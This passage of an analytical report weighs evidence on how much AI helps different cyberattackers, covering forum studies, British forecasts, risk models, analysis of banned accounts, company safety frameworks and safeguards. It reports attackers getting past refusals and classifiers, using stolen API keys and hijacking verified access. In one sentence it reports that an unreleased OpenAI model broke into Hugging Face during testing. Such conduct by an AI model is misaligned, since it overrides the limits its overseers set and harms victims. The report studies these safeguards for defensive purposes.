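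Attackers can already rent tools in this market, which limits the uplift from AI. Suppose, for illustration, that a booter costs $20 a month. A free AI model that builds an equally good tool saves the attacker only that amount. The model is worth more if it does something the booter cannot. It might, because rented services can cheat their customers or disappear after a police raid, and they offer everyone the same product.

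AI can also help unskilled attackers through the people who sell to them. If a skilled programmer uses AI to run three services instead of one, hundreds of customers may get cheaper or better tools without using a chatbot themselves. In forum posts, AI would then appear to help mainly skilled users, even though their customers caused much of the added harm.

Hughes and colleagues describe two possible futures for this market:

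- **Vibercrime** is the smaller change. Skilled criminals become somewhat more productive, and one programmer can maintain more projects. More beginners join in and sell poor software that they do not understand. The business models stay the same.
- **The stand-alone complex** is the larger change, named after the Japanese science-fiction series *Ghost in the Shell*. AI agents supply "cybercrime-gang-in-a-box" systems, so one person can automate most of what a network of specialists now does. People would still do some of the work, and rival systems would compete for the same infected computers and customers.

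The forums contained some elements of both futures, but neither had come about. Even vibercrime depends on AI lowering the skill barrier, and the researchers saw little evidence that it had. They also found almost no discussion of using agents to run booters or launder money.

### Does AI lower the skill barrier?

Google takes the opposite view. It says the underground market for AI tools matured in 2025, with products for phishing, malware and finding software flaws, and that this lowered the barrier for less sophisticated attackers. Muncaster (2026), in *Infosecurity Europe*, likewise reports a surge in AI crime tools on the dark web, based on work by Halcyon's Cynthia Kaiser. But an advertisement shows only that somebody hopes to make a sale, and the Dark AI products had plenty of advertisements too.

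Cybercriminals disagree about how much AI has lowered the barrier to entry. *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI* (Dupont, Whelan and Paquette, 2026) analysed 163 conversations from 21 forums between January and July 2025. One programmer said that AI had lowered the barrier "a little bit" for scripts and phishing emails but that good malware still required advanced knowledge. He then wondered whether he was just trying to protect his job. A French speaker found AI a huge time saver but worried about what it would do for beginners, saying that it "democratises crime, and not just a little."

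The study by Dupont and colleagues included elite forums that admit members only by invitation or after vetting, which makes it a useful check on findings from the more open forums in CrimeBB. Two of the elite forums, XSS and Exploit, supplied 73 of the 163 conversations. The skilled criminals there were not far ahead of those on the open forums. The researchers concluded that AI use was still "experimental curiosity" and looked more promising for scams than for writing malware. Of the 27 criminal AI products that members discussed, 21 came up only once or twice.

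Both studies describe 2025, and models have improved a great deal since. Hughes and colleagues later extended their data to 10 July 2026 and analysed another 575 threads. From January, forum members adopted Claude for coding on a large scale, just as legitimate programmers did. Beginners still complained that they could not get anything useful out of it. Others finished software that nobody would pay for, and some fraudsters were doing low-paid manual work to get by. The researchers concluded that up to mid-2026 AI had caused no major disruption to the hacking side of cybercrime.

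AI has probably lowered the skill needed for some tasks, as the FortiGate break-ins, JadePuffer's extortion attempt and FunkSec's encryptor suggest. But a beginner with working code still has to choose a victim, collect payment and avoid arrest.

### Notable cases and typical users

Hughes and colleagues are wary of company reports because security companies have an incentive to present small experiments as a major trend and generally don't publish their data. They cite outside researchers who questioned how much of the work AI had really done in Anthropic's 2025 espionage case. Dupont and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which security professionals quickly debunked a report from MIT's business school claiming that 80% of ransomware attacks used AI.

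Such incentives affect how a company describes a case more than whether it happened. For example, the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates did post a victim's data on a public website. Selection bias is a bigger problem. A company picks cases because they are unusual, so readers can learn little from them about the usual case.

Forum studies also have a selection bias, probably in the opposite direction, because people who fail ask for help while those who succeed have good reason to keep quiet. Suppose that 10,000 beginners try hacking with AI. Ten of them each break into 20 organisations and the rest get nowhere, so AI has added 200 victims. A researcher who picks 300 of the beginners at random will probably miss all ten and conclude that AI is useless to beginners. A company that publishes only the worst cases will describe only those ten and conclude that AI makes beginners dangerous.

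Hughes and colleagues argue that real gains would leave traces on the forums even if the most successful users said nothing, because when a method works, somebody normally starts selling it or writing guides to it. The argument is reasonable for methods that people can package and sell. It is weaker for a small crew that earns more by keeping a method to itself, and it does not apply to state hackers, who have no need to sell anything.

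Forum talk is also uncertain evidence of crime. *Assessing Crime Disclosure Patterns in a Large-Scale Cybercrime Forum* (Hoheisel, Junger and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to classify about 121,000 opening posts from a leaked forum database covering January 2015 to May 2016. About a quarter were openly criminal, and another 41% were in a grey area. The rest were mostly harmless, including chat about films and photo editing. So some of the beginners who get nothing from AI may never have been likely to attack anyone. Dupont and colleagues also point out that some apparent criminals may be undercover police or security analysts.

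| Source | What it draws on | Good evidence of | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hughes and colleagues | Open forums, late 2022 to July 2026 | What many low-level offenders try and complain about | Closed groups, states and people who keep quiet |
| Dupont and colleagues | 21 forums, some of them elite, in early to mid-2025 | Opinions of more skilled criminals | Trade secrets and the agents of 2026 |
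| Anthropic's threat reports | Requests to its own models | What an attacker asked AI to do | Typical misuse and other companies' models |
| Security companies' investigations | Break-ins and the tools attackers leave behind | Damage to victims | AI use that leaves no trace, and attacks that fail early |

### Newer evidence from the forums

The most recent large forum study suggests that AI has spread unevenly among fraudsters. *All the Pieces Matter!* (Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues, 2026) covers 67,976 posts and 305,048 comments from nine communities on the dark-web forum Dread, up to January 2026. Only 1,102 of these posts and comments (0.3%) mentioned AI, and 62% of those were in the hacking community. The bank fraud community had three mentions and the money laundering community had five.

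Even in the hacking community, AI came up in only about 1% of posts and comments, so Sundriyal and colleagues overstate its presence when they write that it "saturates" the communities where members share knowledge. Their list of 32 search terms also appears to leave out the plain word "AI", so they must have missed some discussions. The scarcity of discussion about laundering is still informative, and it fits the extortion cases, in which AI sped up the theft but did little to help anyone get paid.

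Their data also supports the picture of a market of specialists, since 71.6% of the 50,761 users posted about only one stage of fraud, such as obtaining card data or forging documents. AI expertise may be becoming another specialism. Sophos' *AI in the underground*, a 2026 review of forum posts, found more offers since January to hire or work with people who know how to use AI. It also found sellers adding an AI label to familiar hacking tools, but did not test whether the advertised products worked. *Cybercriminals Are Worried About AI Taking Their Jobs Too* (Palmer, 2026) describes fears in the same posts of losing work to AI. If malware writers are right to worry, their customers must be getting some benefit from AI.

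Security companies' newer reports describe much faster change. *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026) describes a shift towards "industrial-scale" use of AI, based partly on break-ins that Google investigated and on activity involving its Gemini models. *AI is Handling Cyber Attacks for Criminals* (Mousicos, 2026) reports on a November study which found that criminals were using agents to carry out attack campaigns. By contrast, *AI-as-a-service* (Sandle, 2026) describes criminals who share prompts, tools and access to expand existing kinds of fraud, which is close to what Hughes and colleagues found.

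*Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company Bitsight found an autonomous hacking tool, powered by stolen API keys, for sale on criminal forums. This comes closest to the evidence that Hughes and colleagues expected to see after a real breakthrough, though repeat customers would be better evidence than an advertisement that the tool works. Bitsight also reported a 67% rise in discussion of AI agents, but the amount of discussion can overstate or understate how much criminals use AI. Many forum threads about AI only discuss the news. Posts about using AI to write spam articles peaked early and then declined, which Hughes and colleagues think happened because the method had started to work and people no longer needed to ask about it.

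## Three attempts to rank attackers by uplift

Case studies and forum posts are a poor basis for ranking attackers, because nobody chose them to be comparable. Three organisations have each tried to place many kinds of attacker on one scale. A British government agency used analysts' judgement, the research organisation SaferAI built a numerical model, and Anthropic scored accounts it had banned. The three scales measure different things, so an attacker near the top of one may be near the bottom of another.

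### The British forecast of 2024

In January 2024 the British government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) forecast how much AI would help attackers over the next two years. Its report, *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, draws partly on classified intelligence, so outsiders cannot check all the evidence. The report sorts attackers into three groups and rates the uplift each would get in five kinds of task.

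| Task | Hacktivists, opportunistic criminals, less-skilled hackers for hire | Organised crime, companies that sell to states, other capable states | Highly capable states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Uplift | Moderate | Moderate |
| Social engineering, including phishing | Significant (from low base) | Uplift | Uplift |
| Malware and other tools | Moderate (from low base) | Minimal | Possible uplift |
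| Lateral movement (spreading from one hacked computer to others) | None | Minimal | Minimal |
| Taking data out | Uplift | Uplift | Uplift |

NCSC's scale runs from "minimal" to "significant", with plain "uplift" ranking above "moderate". NCSC didn't assign numbers to these terms, so "significant" could mean twice as many successful attacks or ten times as many.

The least skilled group has the highest rating in social engineering, or tricking people into giving up access or information. NCSC reasoned that AI could write convincing messages without the spelling and translation mistakes that often reveal a fake email. A state agency could presumably already hire good writers, so it had less to gain.

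The phrase "from low base" shows that NCSC was thinking about relative uplift. It considered highly capable states best placed to use AI in advanced operations, and it did not predict that hacktivists would do more damage than states. The forecast can therefore support both the claim that AI helps beginners most and the claim that it helps leading states most.

NCSC based its malware ratings on the assumption that AI could write malware that evades detection only if someone trained it on good examples. It thought a few leading states might have large enough collections of these. Organised criminals had no such collection and were already fairly skilled, which may be why they got the lowest rating.

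NCSC's written explanation doesn't fit these ratings very well. NCSC predicts that any limited help with malware would highly likely go only to already capable attackers, yet in the table it rates novices as getting more help than established gangs. It may have meant that novices would improve a lot by their own standards and still produce little of use.

### How the forecast aged

NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* (May 2025) puts attackers in much the same order, though without a table. NCSC expected AI to help novices and hacktivists "from a low base", mainly with opportunistic information gathering and disruption, while only highly capable states could use AI's full potential in the near term. Its main concern had moved from social engineering to finding and exploiting software flaws. It thought fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely by 2027 but warned that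 "technical surprise is likely".

By 2026 the assumption about training data looked wrong, because attackers were using ordinary commercial models to write and disguise malware. Anthropic mentions no specially trained model even for GTG-20006, the Russian espionage operation whose agents rebuilt its malware.

The prediction that AI would give the least skilled attackers no help with lateral movement is also out of date. One counterexample is the attacker of low to medium skill who broke into FortiGate firewalls and, in several organisations, went on to copy every user's login credentials. JadePuffer's agent also moved from one server to another. The French-speaking hacktivist is a weaker example, because that person gained internal access to at least 14 organisations but Anthropic does not describe them moving between machines inside those organisations. These attacks came to light in 2026,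 around or after the end of the forecast's two years, so the ranking may have been reasonable when NCSC made it.

The prediction about full automation has held up better. Agents now carry out most steps of some attacks, but people chose JadePuffer's target and set up its infrastructure. Its botched ransom note also showed little sophistication.

NCSC has since extended its projections to 2028 in *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), part of its annual review for 2026, it expects AI to make hostile groups faster and more efficient without fundamentally changing their goals. NCSC also warns in the review that AI malware is likely to hit British infrastructure by 2028 (Constantin, *NCSC annual review*, 2026).

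Richard Horne, head of the NCSC, warned in November 2026 of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents within months. Martin (2026) adds in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in the exploitation of software flaws. Horne blames flaws that organisations have tolerated for too long and that attackers can now find on a huge scale. If he is right, AI should be especially useful to attackers who will take any victim, such as extortion crews and the pro-Russia collectives. Finding many unpatched systems elsewhere doesn't help a spy who needs to get into one particular ministry.

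### How SaferAI's risk models work

Murray and colleagues tried to quantify these differences by estimating the four factors of expected harm for each of nine scenarios, first without AI and then with it. Each scenario combines an attacker on the OC scale with a type of target and a method.

| Attacker | Scenario | Main aim | Expected harm with AI of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Phishing and invoice fraud | Money | Rose most |
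| OC2 | Data theft using bought passwords | Money | Rose |
| OC2 | Stealing passwords to sell | Money | Rose |
| OC3 | Denial of service | Disruption, sometimes for ransom | Rose |
| OC3 | Ransomware against a small or medium-sized company | Money | Rose |
| OC3 | Ransomware against a large company | Money | Fell |
| OC4 | Sabotage of a regional electricity company | Disruption | Rose |
| OC4 | Sabotage of a major electricity company | Disruption | Rose |
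| OC5 | Espionage against a weapons maker | Secrets | Fell |

The work starts with a baseline drawn from past incidents, police and company reports, and a review by one expert per scenario. In the ransomware scenario for smaller companies, an attacker has a 60% chance of getting in, then a 50% chance of running malicious code, 70% of gaining administrator powers, 65% of moving through the network and 80% of deploying the ransomware. About 30% of victims pay. Multiplying these figures gives an 11% chance of a technically successful attack and about a 3% chance of being paid, leaving aside steps that are almost certain to work.

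The researchers then linked each factor to a **benchmark**, a standard test of AI ability. They used Cybench, a set of puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench, a set of real software flaws from programmes that pay people for finding them. For a given factor, an expert imagines an AI that can solve the test's problems up to a certain difficulty and estimates, for example, how often a ransomware crew with that AI would get into a company. Anyone can then use these estimates to convert a new model's test score into expected harm.

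Expert estimates were the hardest to get. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part. They assessed only the scenario about ransomware against smaller companies, which has ten factors and five levels of difficulty, so each specialist had to make 50 estimates. For each one, they gave a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence in that range. They then discussed the results online and made all the estimates again. One specialist gave a figure three times lower than the baseline for a world without AI, apparently because they had overlooked the baseline.

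For the other eight scenarios, the researchers asked the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play five imaginary specialists, including a malware analyst and a former intelligence analyst. One human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

The last step is a **simulation**. In each run, a computer picks a value for every factor from one expert's ranges and multiplies the values to estimate a year's harm. Many runs, spread across the experts, produce an average and show how uncertain it is.

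### What the models found

Amateur phishing gained most from AI, but uplift was not consistently linked to an attacker's capacity. Harm rose in both OC4 scenarios, but of the two OC3 ransomware scenarios, it rose in one and fell in the other. None of the four factors consistently explained the increases, and attempts per attacker was never the biggest cause. The simulated experts thought more attempts would increase the risk of arrest and require more infrastructure.

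The result for phishing agrees with NCSC's forecast that the least skilled would gain most from social engineering. However, neither benchmark tests social engineering. The simulated experts had to infer how well an AI would write a deceptive email from how well it solved hacking puzzles, so the model's result is only weak extra evidence for the forecast.

The falls in harm are even less reliable. The simulated experts thought AI tools could mislead skilled attackers and slow them down, which is possible, but the falls also have a statistical cause. In an invented example, baseline harm is usually $10 million a year, with a one-in-ten chance of $100 million, so the average is $19 million. An expert then predicts that AI will raise the usual harm to $12 million but leaves out the rare disaster. The average drops to $12 million, although the expert thinks AI makes a typical year worse. Murray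 and colleagues found that the simulated experts often gave ranges that were too narrow and symmetrical in this way.

The simulated experts were also more cautious than the human experts. In the scenario both groups estimated, their chances of success were within 6% of the human figures on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were sometimes 70% lower. These differences multiply, and the human experts expected much larger increases in total harm, sometimes more than ten times larger. If human experts disagreed with the AI that much about only some of the other scenarios, the ranking could change completely.

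A limit on the ransomware crew's gains is easier to trust because it follows from the baseline. If AI made every technical step certain to work, 30% of attempts would end in payment instead of 3%, a ninefold rise. A larger increase in paid attacks would require more attempts, more attackers, or victims who are more willing to pay.

The human experts disagreed about whether AI would bring in more attackers. Some argued that the main barrier to joining a ransomware group isn't technical. LockBit, for example, asked new partners for a deposit of one bitcoin, and victims take a threat more seriously when it comes from a group they have heard of. Others thought newcomers, especially in countries with weak policing, could work without a group by using old ransomware code that anyone can obtain.

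They also debated whether helping the weaker crews would matter much. It would raise the average crew's skill, but the weaker crews may carry out few of the attacks. One expert pointed out that eight sellers account for 80% of the advertisements for access to hacked networks. If ransomware attacks are similarly concentrated among a few crews, doubling the success of the weakest half might hardly change the total harm.

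SaferAI paired small and large targets to see whether AI helps attackers move up to richer victims. For ransomware, the modelled number of attackers rose for smaller companies but increased little for large ones. For electricity companies, the number of attackers rose more for large targets, but the number of successful attacks rose more for small ones. Neither pair clearly supports the idea that AI lets small-time attackers threaten the biggest organisations.

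### What the models leave out

The AI scores date from October 2025 and were low even then. The BountyBench score came from an older OpenAI model because Murray and colleagues had no results for newer ones. They also modelled an AI that can solve every problem in both tests, and estimated much more harm from attackers who had it. By late 2026 that scenario may be closer to reality than the one labelled as current. They advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions.

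The models may understate the harm from espionage because they measure harm only in dollars. The theft of a missile design may do much less harm to the manufacturer than to the country that relies on the missile.

No scenario has an attacker with a political cause of their own. SaferAI infers motive from the attacker and the method, so it assumes that an amateur who sends phishing emails is after money. The scenario about stealing passwords to sell lists the Russian state group Midnight Blizzard among its historical examples. The methods may be alike, but a spy agency uses a stolen password very differently from a criminal who sells it for a few hundred dollars.

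### Anthropic's 832 banned accounts

Unlike the other two, Anthropic has a record of what attackers asked an AI to do. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They compared each account's activity with MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' methods. The catalogue has 14 *tactics*, such as gaining access to a system or stealing data, and hundreds of more specific *techniques*.

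Most of the attackers used Claude to prepare. About two-thirds used it to develop malware, and 84% used it to avoid detection in at least one way. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, used it for lateral movement.

Guru and colleagues gave every account a risk score from 0 to 100. The score adds up three parts: how threatening the attacker is, how much the model contributed to the harm requested, and the actual or potential impact. Security analysts more often multiply such parts, because an attack cannot succeed if one is missing. The score adds them instead because Anthropic wanted to notice attackers before they succeeded. For example, an inexperienced user might accidentally create a program that spreads from computer to computer. Addition still produces a warning in that case, whereas multiplication would give a score of zero because the user has no malicious intent.

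The score therefore measures how concerned Anthropic should be about an account, and only one of its three parts is close to uplift. As an invented example, suppose each part is worth up to ten points. A beginner gets one point for threat, nine for the model's contribution and eight for impact. A professional spy gets nine, two and seven. Both score 18, though the beginner depended on AI and the spy hardly needed it.

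The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues conclude that more attackers are using AI and that their activity is riskier. The figures support only the conclusion about risk, because a share of 832 selected accounts cannot show whether the total number of attackers is growing.

Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may partly explain the rise in risk. They also selected only accounts with enough detail to match against the catalogue, which probably favours attackers who gave Claude a lot of work. But the type of work changed as one would expect if the risk really grew. Searching for user accounts inside a network became 8.9% more common and automated theft of data 6.2% more common, while building malware and similar tools became 12% less common.

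### Skill and lateral movement

An attacker's technical skill was a poor guide to the rest of the risk score. Skill is part of the score, so Guru and colleagues removed it before comparing the two. The correlation was 0.28, where 0 means no consistent relationship and 1 means the two always rise together. Skill therefore explains about 8% of the variation in the rest of the score.

Guru and colleagues take this as evidence that the attackers who gain most from AI are not necessarily the most skilled. They may be right, but the score combines uplift with impact. Beginners may rely more on the model while experts do more damage, and a combined score could hide both patterns. Separate correlations for the model's contribution and for impact would be more informative.

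Lateral movement was the strongest sign of a high-risk account. The 54 accounts that used AI for it scored an average of 56.4 out of 100, compared with 46.8 for all 832 accounts. These attackers used Claude inside a victim's network, where mistakes can alert the defenders and every network is different. The gap is modest, and some of it may come from the scoring, since Guru and colleagues treat this kind of activity as especially harmful.

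Attackers of all kinds rarely used AI for lateral movement in 2025 and early 2026, as NCSC had forecast. But Guru and colleagues saw more people with low or medium skill using models in live operations during the second half of their study, which NCSC had not expected.

### GTG-1002 and the problem with counting techniques

GTG-1002, the suspected state-sponsored espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, got the maximum score of 100. It broke into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. It used 30 techniques across 13 of the 14 tactics, but dozens of medium-risk attackers had a similar range, and several low-risk ones used more than 30 techniques.

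Investigators have often seen the use of many techniques as a sign of a well-funded team. Guru and colleagues suggest that the 16 techniques used by the typical account might have looked like the work of such a team five years earlier. A beginner with a chatbot can try 30 techniques in a week without succeeding at any.

A list of techniques also does not show whether the attacker or the AI did the work. One attacker might ask Claude how to move through a network and then type the commands by hand, while another lets an agent do it against many organisations at once. Both would get the same entry. GTG-1002 connected Claude Code to ordinary security-testing tools so that the AI could carry out many stages of an attack in sequence and decide what to do next. Even if outside researchers were right to doubt how much the AI did, GTG-1002 still used it for more than advice.

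In June 2026, Guru and colleagues expected the software around a model to become the main difference between dangerous attackers and the rest. That difference may not last either. By September, Anthropic was reporting that free agent frameworks gave anyone much of what GTG-1002's operators had built for themselves. The French-speaking hacktivist was using one of these frameworks.

### Has intent replaced sophistication?

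Anthropic went further in its September 2026 threat report, arguing that the main difference between state-sponsored groups and smaller criminal ones is "no longer sophistication but intent", because AI has given both the same advanced capabilities. It cites the hacktivist, the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates and GTG-20006, all of whom used agents to attack many victims, build custom tools and process large amounts of stolen data.

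Part of the argument is convincing. Investigators had long treated a sophisticated attack as a sign of a state, as CyberScoop notes, and they can no longer rely on that. Suppose states ran 90 of the 100 campaigns that used custom-built tools in a year before AI, and AI then let criminals and hacktivists run another 110. States would now account for 90 of 210 such campaigns, or 43%, so custom tools alone would be weak evidence that a state was responsible.

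In this example, however, the states are as capable as ever, and nothing suggests that the newcomers can attack a difficult target as well as the states can. Anthropic's conclusion that both have the same capabilities needs different evidence. Its cases show that different attackers can use similar tools to attack many organisations, but a political party's website is presumably much easier to break into than a defence ministry.

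Anthropic's choice of notable cases also leaves out attackers who tried the same tools and failed, such as the frustrated beginners in the forum study by Hughes and colleagues. Comparing only successful attackers will make attackers look more alike than they are.

The threat report also contains evidence against its own claim. A person directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins, so the quality of human direction presumably still matters.

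Intent does not reliably separate attackers either. It is unclear who the students in Changsha were working for, and FunkSec mixed a cause with extortion and a wish for recognition. Investigators who can no longer identify an attacker by skill may find motive even harder to observe.

A narrower version of Anthropic's claim would fit the evidence better: AI has reduced the difference in labour and tools between attackers, so skill is a less useful clue to who they are. Attackers still differ in judgement, patience and access, and these differences are likely to matter most against well-defended targets.

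### Separating motive from skill

None of the three rankings isolates the effect of motive. NCSC groups hacktivists with opportunistic criminals because both have little skill. SaferAI gives each scenario a single motive but also varies the attacker's budget, target and method between scenarios. Guru and colleagues include intent in their score but publish no separate results for political, criminal and state-sponsored accounts.

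Ranking attackers by motive can easily produce a false pattern when the groups differ in skill. Suppose AI makes novices ten times as effective and experts twice as effective, whatever their motive. If 80% of hacktivists and 20% of criminals are novices, the average hacktivist becomes 8.4 times as effective and the average criminal 3.6 times. Hacktivists would seem to benefit more than twice as much because of their motive, although the difference comes entirely from skill.

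A fair test would compare attackers who have similar skill and money but different motives. Anthropic could attempt this with its own records, if it can identify enough of the people behind the accounts. Controlled trials are less suitable because they can randomly assign access to an AI model but not motives, such as a cause someone would work on unpaid for a month or a gang's need for money. RAND has run one such trial on AI and hacking, and *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a significant gap in knowledge about how the risk is spread across attackers, especially those below expert level.

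Motive may still affect how much AI helps attackers of equal skill. Anthropic notes that AI reduces the resources an attack takes but leaves the potential rewards largely unchanged. This matters most to attackers who already found an attack almost worthwhile. A criminal might have passed over a victim because the likely ransom was slightly too small, while a hacktivist may have wanted to attack the same target for years and lacked only the time.

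## Threat models and safeguards aimed at different attackers

If motive affects which attacks are worth attempting, it should also matter to the companies trying to prevent them. AI companies describe the attackers they plan for in *safety frameworks*, published policies on how capable a model can become before it needs stronger protection. These descriptions form a threat model, an account of who might attack, with what means and with what goals. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google describe attackers' means in some detail but hardly mention their goals.

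### How three companies describe attackers

The descriptions below come from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

| Company | Least skilled | Groups | Most capable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | People with "basic technical backgrounds", such as a science degree | "A well-resourced team" with millions of dollars and recent PhDs | Users backed by "top-tier states" |
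| OpenAI | "Novice actors", meaning "anyone with a basic relevant technical background" | "Small organizations" | "An expert" developing a new biological threat |
| Google | "Low to medium resourced actors" | Same phrase | None named as a user |

The companies plan for different dangers. Anthropic's first two descriptions apply to chemical and biological weapons. It mentions states in its threshold for AI that could automate the work of top research teams. For biological and chemical threats, OpenAI plans for novices and experts, and for hacking it plans for small organisations. Google's phrase applies to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Google names no attacker in its threshold for cyberattacks, although it notes that well-resourced states might want to steal a model that reaches it.

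The companies also use different baselines. Google compares an attacker's prospects with what they would be in a world without generative AI. For biological and chemical threats from novices, OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's threshold for new kinds of weapon gives the best AI models of 2023 as an example baseline. A company with an older baseline will find more uplift in the same model, because it also counts the help that earlier chatbots gave.

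OpenAI recently named an attacker in its cyber thresholds. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes the "High" threshold from an older OpenAI policy. That threshold covers models that remove bottlenecks to larger cyber operations, but it does not specify who carries out the operations. The governance framework uses nearly the same wording and adds "small organizations".

OpenAI's highest cyber threshold, "Critical", still doesn't specify a type of attacker. According to *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches it if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack when given only a goal. Leaving out the attacker makes some sense at this level, since a model that needs no skilled operator could be dangerous in almost anyone's hands.

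In September 2026 OpenAI concluded that its Astra model had reached the Critical level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warns that a malicious person could misuse the model or that the model could take harmful actions nobody asked for. The second route to serious harm involves no human attacker. OpenAI had reason to take it seriously, because another of its unreleased models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during testing. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI is now rewriting its older policy, so its definitions may change again.

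### What the definitions leave out

None of these definitions mentions motive, groups that combine a cause with crime, or attackers who buy access from thieves. Leaving out motive is defensible. To decide whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, a company mainly needs to know what that person can already do. Motives are also hard to establish, as the cases of the Changsha students and the KillSec hackers showed.

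Motive affects how attackers respond to a safeguard. An extortion crew that loses a week getting around one may decide that the attack is no longer profitable. A hacktivist who has already put a month of unpaid work into a campaign has less reason to stop. The same delay could therefore prevent more extortion than political hacking.

Hybrid groups are hard to classify because their resources can change much faster than their skill. A group of volunteers may count as "low resourced" until a government starts paying for its tools. Stolen access also makes attackers hard to classify. Anthropic's policy covers attackers who use its products and attackers who steal a model's *weights*, the files that make up the model. Someone with a stolen API key belongs in the first category but looks like an established customer. A company that expects novices to have cheap personal accounts could overlook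 one who is using a large firm's key.

The frameworks also focus on much larger harms than most attackers cause. OpenAI's definition of severe harm includes risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident. The theft of party membership lists falls far below that threshold. One of OpenAI's examples for its lowest cyber tier is "coordinated campaigns affecting multiple organizations", which could describe many of the extortion cases. Companies deal with such attackers mainly through usage rules and misuse investigation teams, so a framework's threat model covers only some of the attackers a company tries to stop.

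### Which safeguards affect which attackers

The table gives a rough judgement of each safeguard, based on documented cases rather than controlled tests. "Slows" means the attacker loses time or money but can usually continue.

| Safeguard | Novices and lone attackers | Hacktivists | Extortion crews | State-backed teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals and real-time blocking | Stops many | Slows | Slows | Slows slightly |
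| Verified access to the least restricted models | Stops most | Stops most | Slows, unless they hijack a verified account | Slows, unless members have real security jobs |
| Identity and regional checks | Slows | Slows | Misses those with stolen keys | Misses those with good intermediaries |
| Account bans | Stops some | Slows | Slows | Slows slightly |
| Monitoring across sessions | Misses brief use | Can stop long campaigns | Can stop long campaigns | Slows |
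| Reports to authorities | Can stop | Can stop | Can stop where police cooperate | Mostly misses |
| Removing training data | Slows | Slows | Slows slightly | Mostly misses |

### Refusals and real-time blocking

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests. They also run *classifiers*, separate programs that check requests and answers and can block them immediately. Guru and colleagues report that Anthropic's most capable models now have real-time blocks on activities such as ransomware development and mass data theft.

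Refusals have become more reliable. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get past its cyber safeguards, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The improvement in ordinary use may be smaller, because OpenAI designed the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests to defeat earlier models, which makes those models look worse than they are with typical users (*GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026).

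An attacker who keeps trying may get past a safeguard even if it rarely fails. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, since a model that refuses one request will often refuse a similar one. OpenAI therefore also runs tests in which an automated attacker adapts to the model's answers, and the model passes only if it never gives unsafe help.

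Refusals are most effective against people who give up quickly. The beginners on criminal forums complained that their ways around safeguards soon stopped working. The missile cell in Yemen kept going after Claude blocked many of its requests, and some of its other requests got through. Classifiers add a second obstacle, but determined attackers sometimes evade both classifiers and refusals.

These safeguards also hinder defenders. Security teams often have to write exploit code to confirm that a flaw is real, and a model may not be able to distinguish them from criminals. OpenAI warns that Astra's checks may slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long-running tasks and work that seems unrelated to security. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged the limits will prevent some agencies and businesses from fixing weaknesses.

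Developers can reduce the burden on legitimate users by being stricter with suspicious ones. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse a broader range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers high-risk. Most customers avoid these extra refusals, but the approach only helps once OpenAI has noticed suspicious activity. An attacker who opens a new account or buys a stolen key may start with a clean record.

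### Verified access for security professionals

Another approach is to give known defenders a less restricted service. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program lets security professionals continue higher-risk work that could serve either attack or defence. OpenAI says its equivalent, Trusted Access for Cyber, has graduated tiers that give legitimate experts more capable and more permissive models.

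OpenAI was more selective with Astra. Fortune (2026) reports that the first testers with full access to its cyber abilities included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure. OpenAI did not name the organisations. It planned to admit more defenders later through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

Verification should keep out most hacktivists and beginners, who have no security employer to vouch for them, but it is weaker against people who have one. One of the Changsha students had interned at a security company and was interviewing for a hacking job at another, so he might eventually have obtained genuine credentials. Criminals could also steal a verified user's login, which would presumably sell for more than an ordinary key. GTG-50020's attempts to reach an unreleased Claude model through other AI companies show how much effort some criminals will put into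 getting restricted access.

Companies also have a financial reason to admit customers. Fortune describes sales to defenders as a critical source of revenue for OpenAI. A company that earns money from each approval may find it harder to reject unsuitable applicants, though OpenAI will not necessarily accept them.

Verification mainly burdens defenders who are hard to verify, such as independent researchers and volunteers who look after a charity's computers. Large infrastructure companies can prove who they are and have staff to fill in the forms. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, warns that advanced cyber capabilities have particularly serious implications for small, under-resourced operators in critical sectors. If verification favours large organisations, these small operators may get the strongest defensive tools last.

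### Identity checks, regional limits and bans

Google lists user verification among its possible safeguards. Identity checks make it riskier to misuse a model under one's own name. They might deter someone with a job and an address more than a criminal who already trades in stolen identities.

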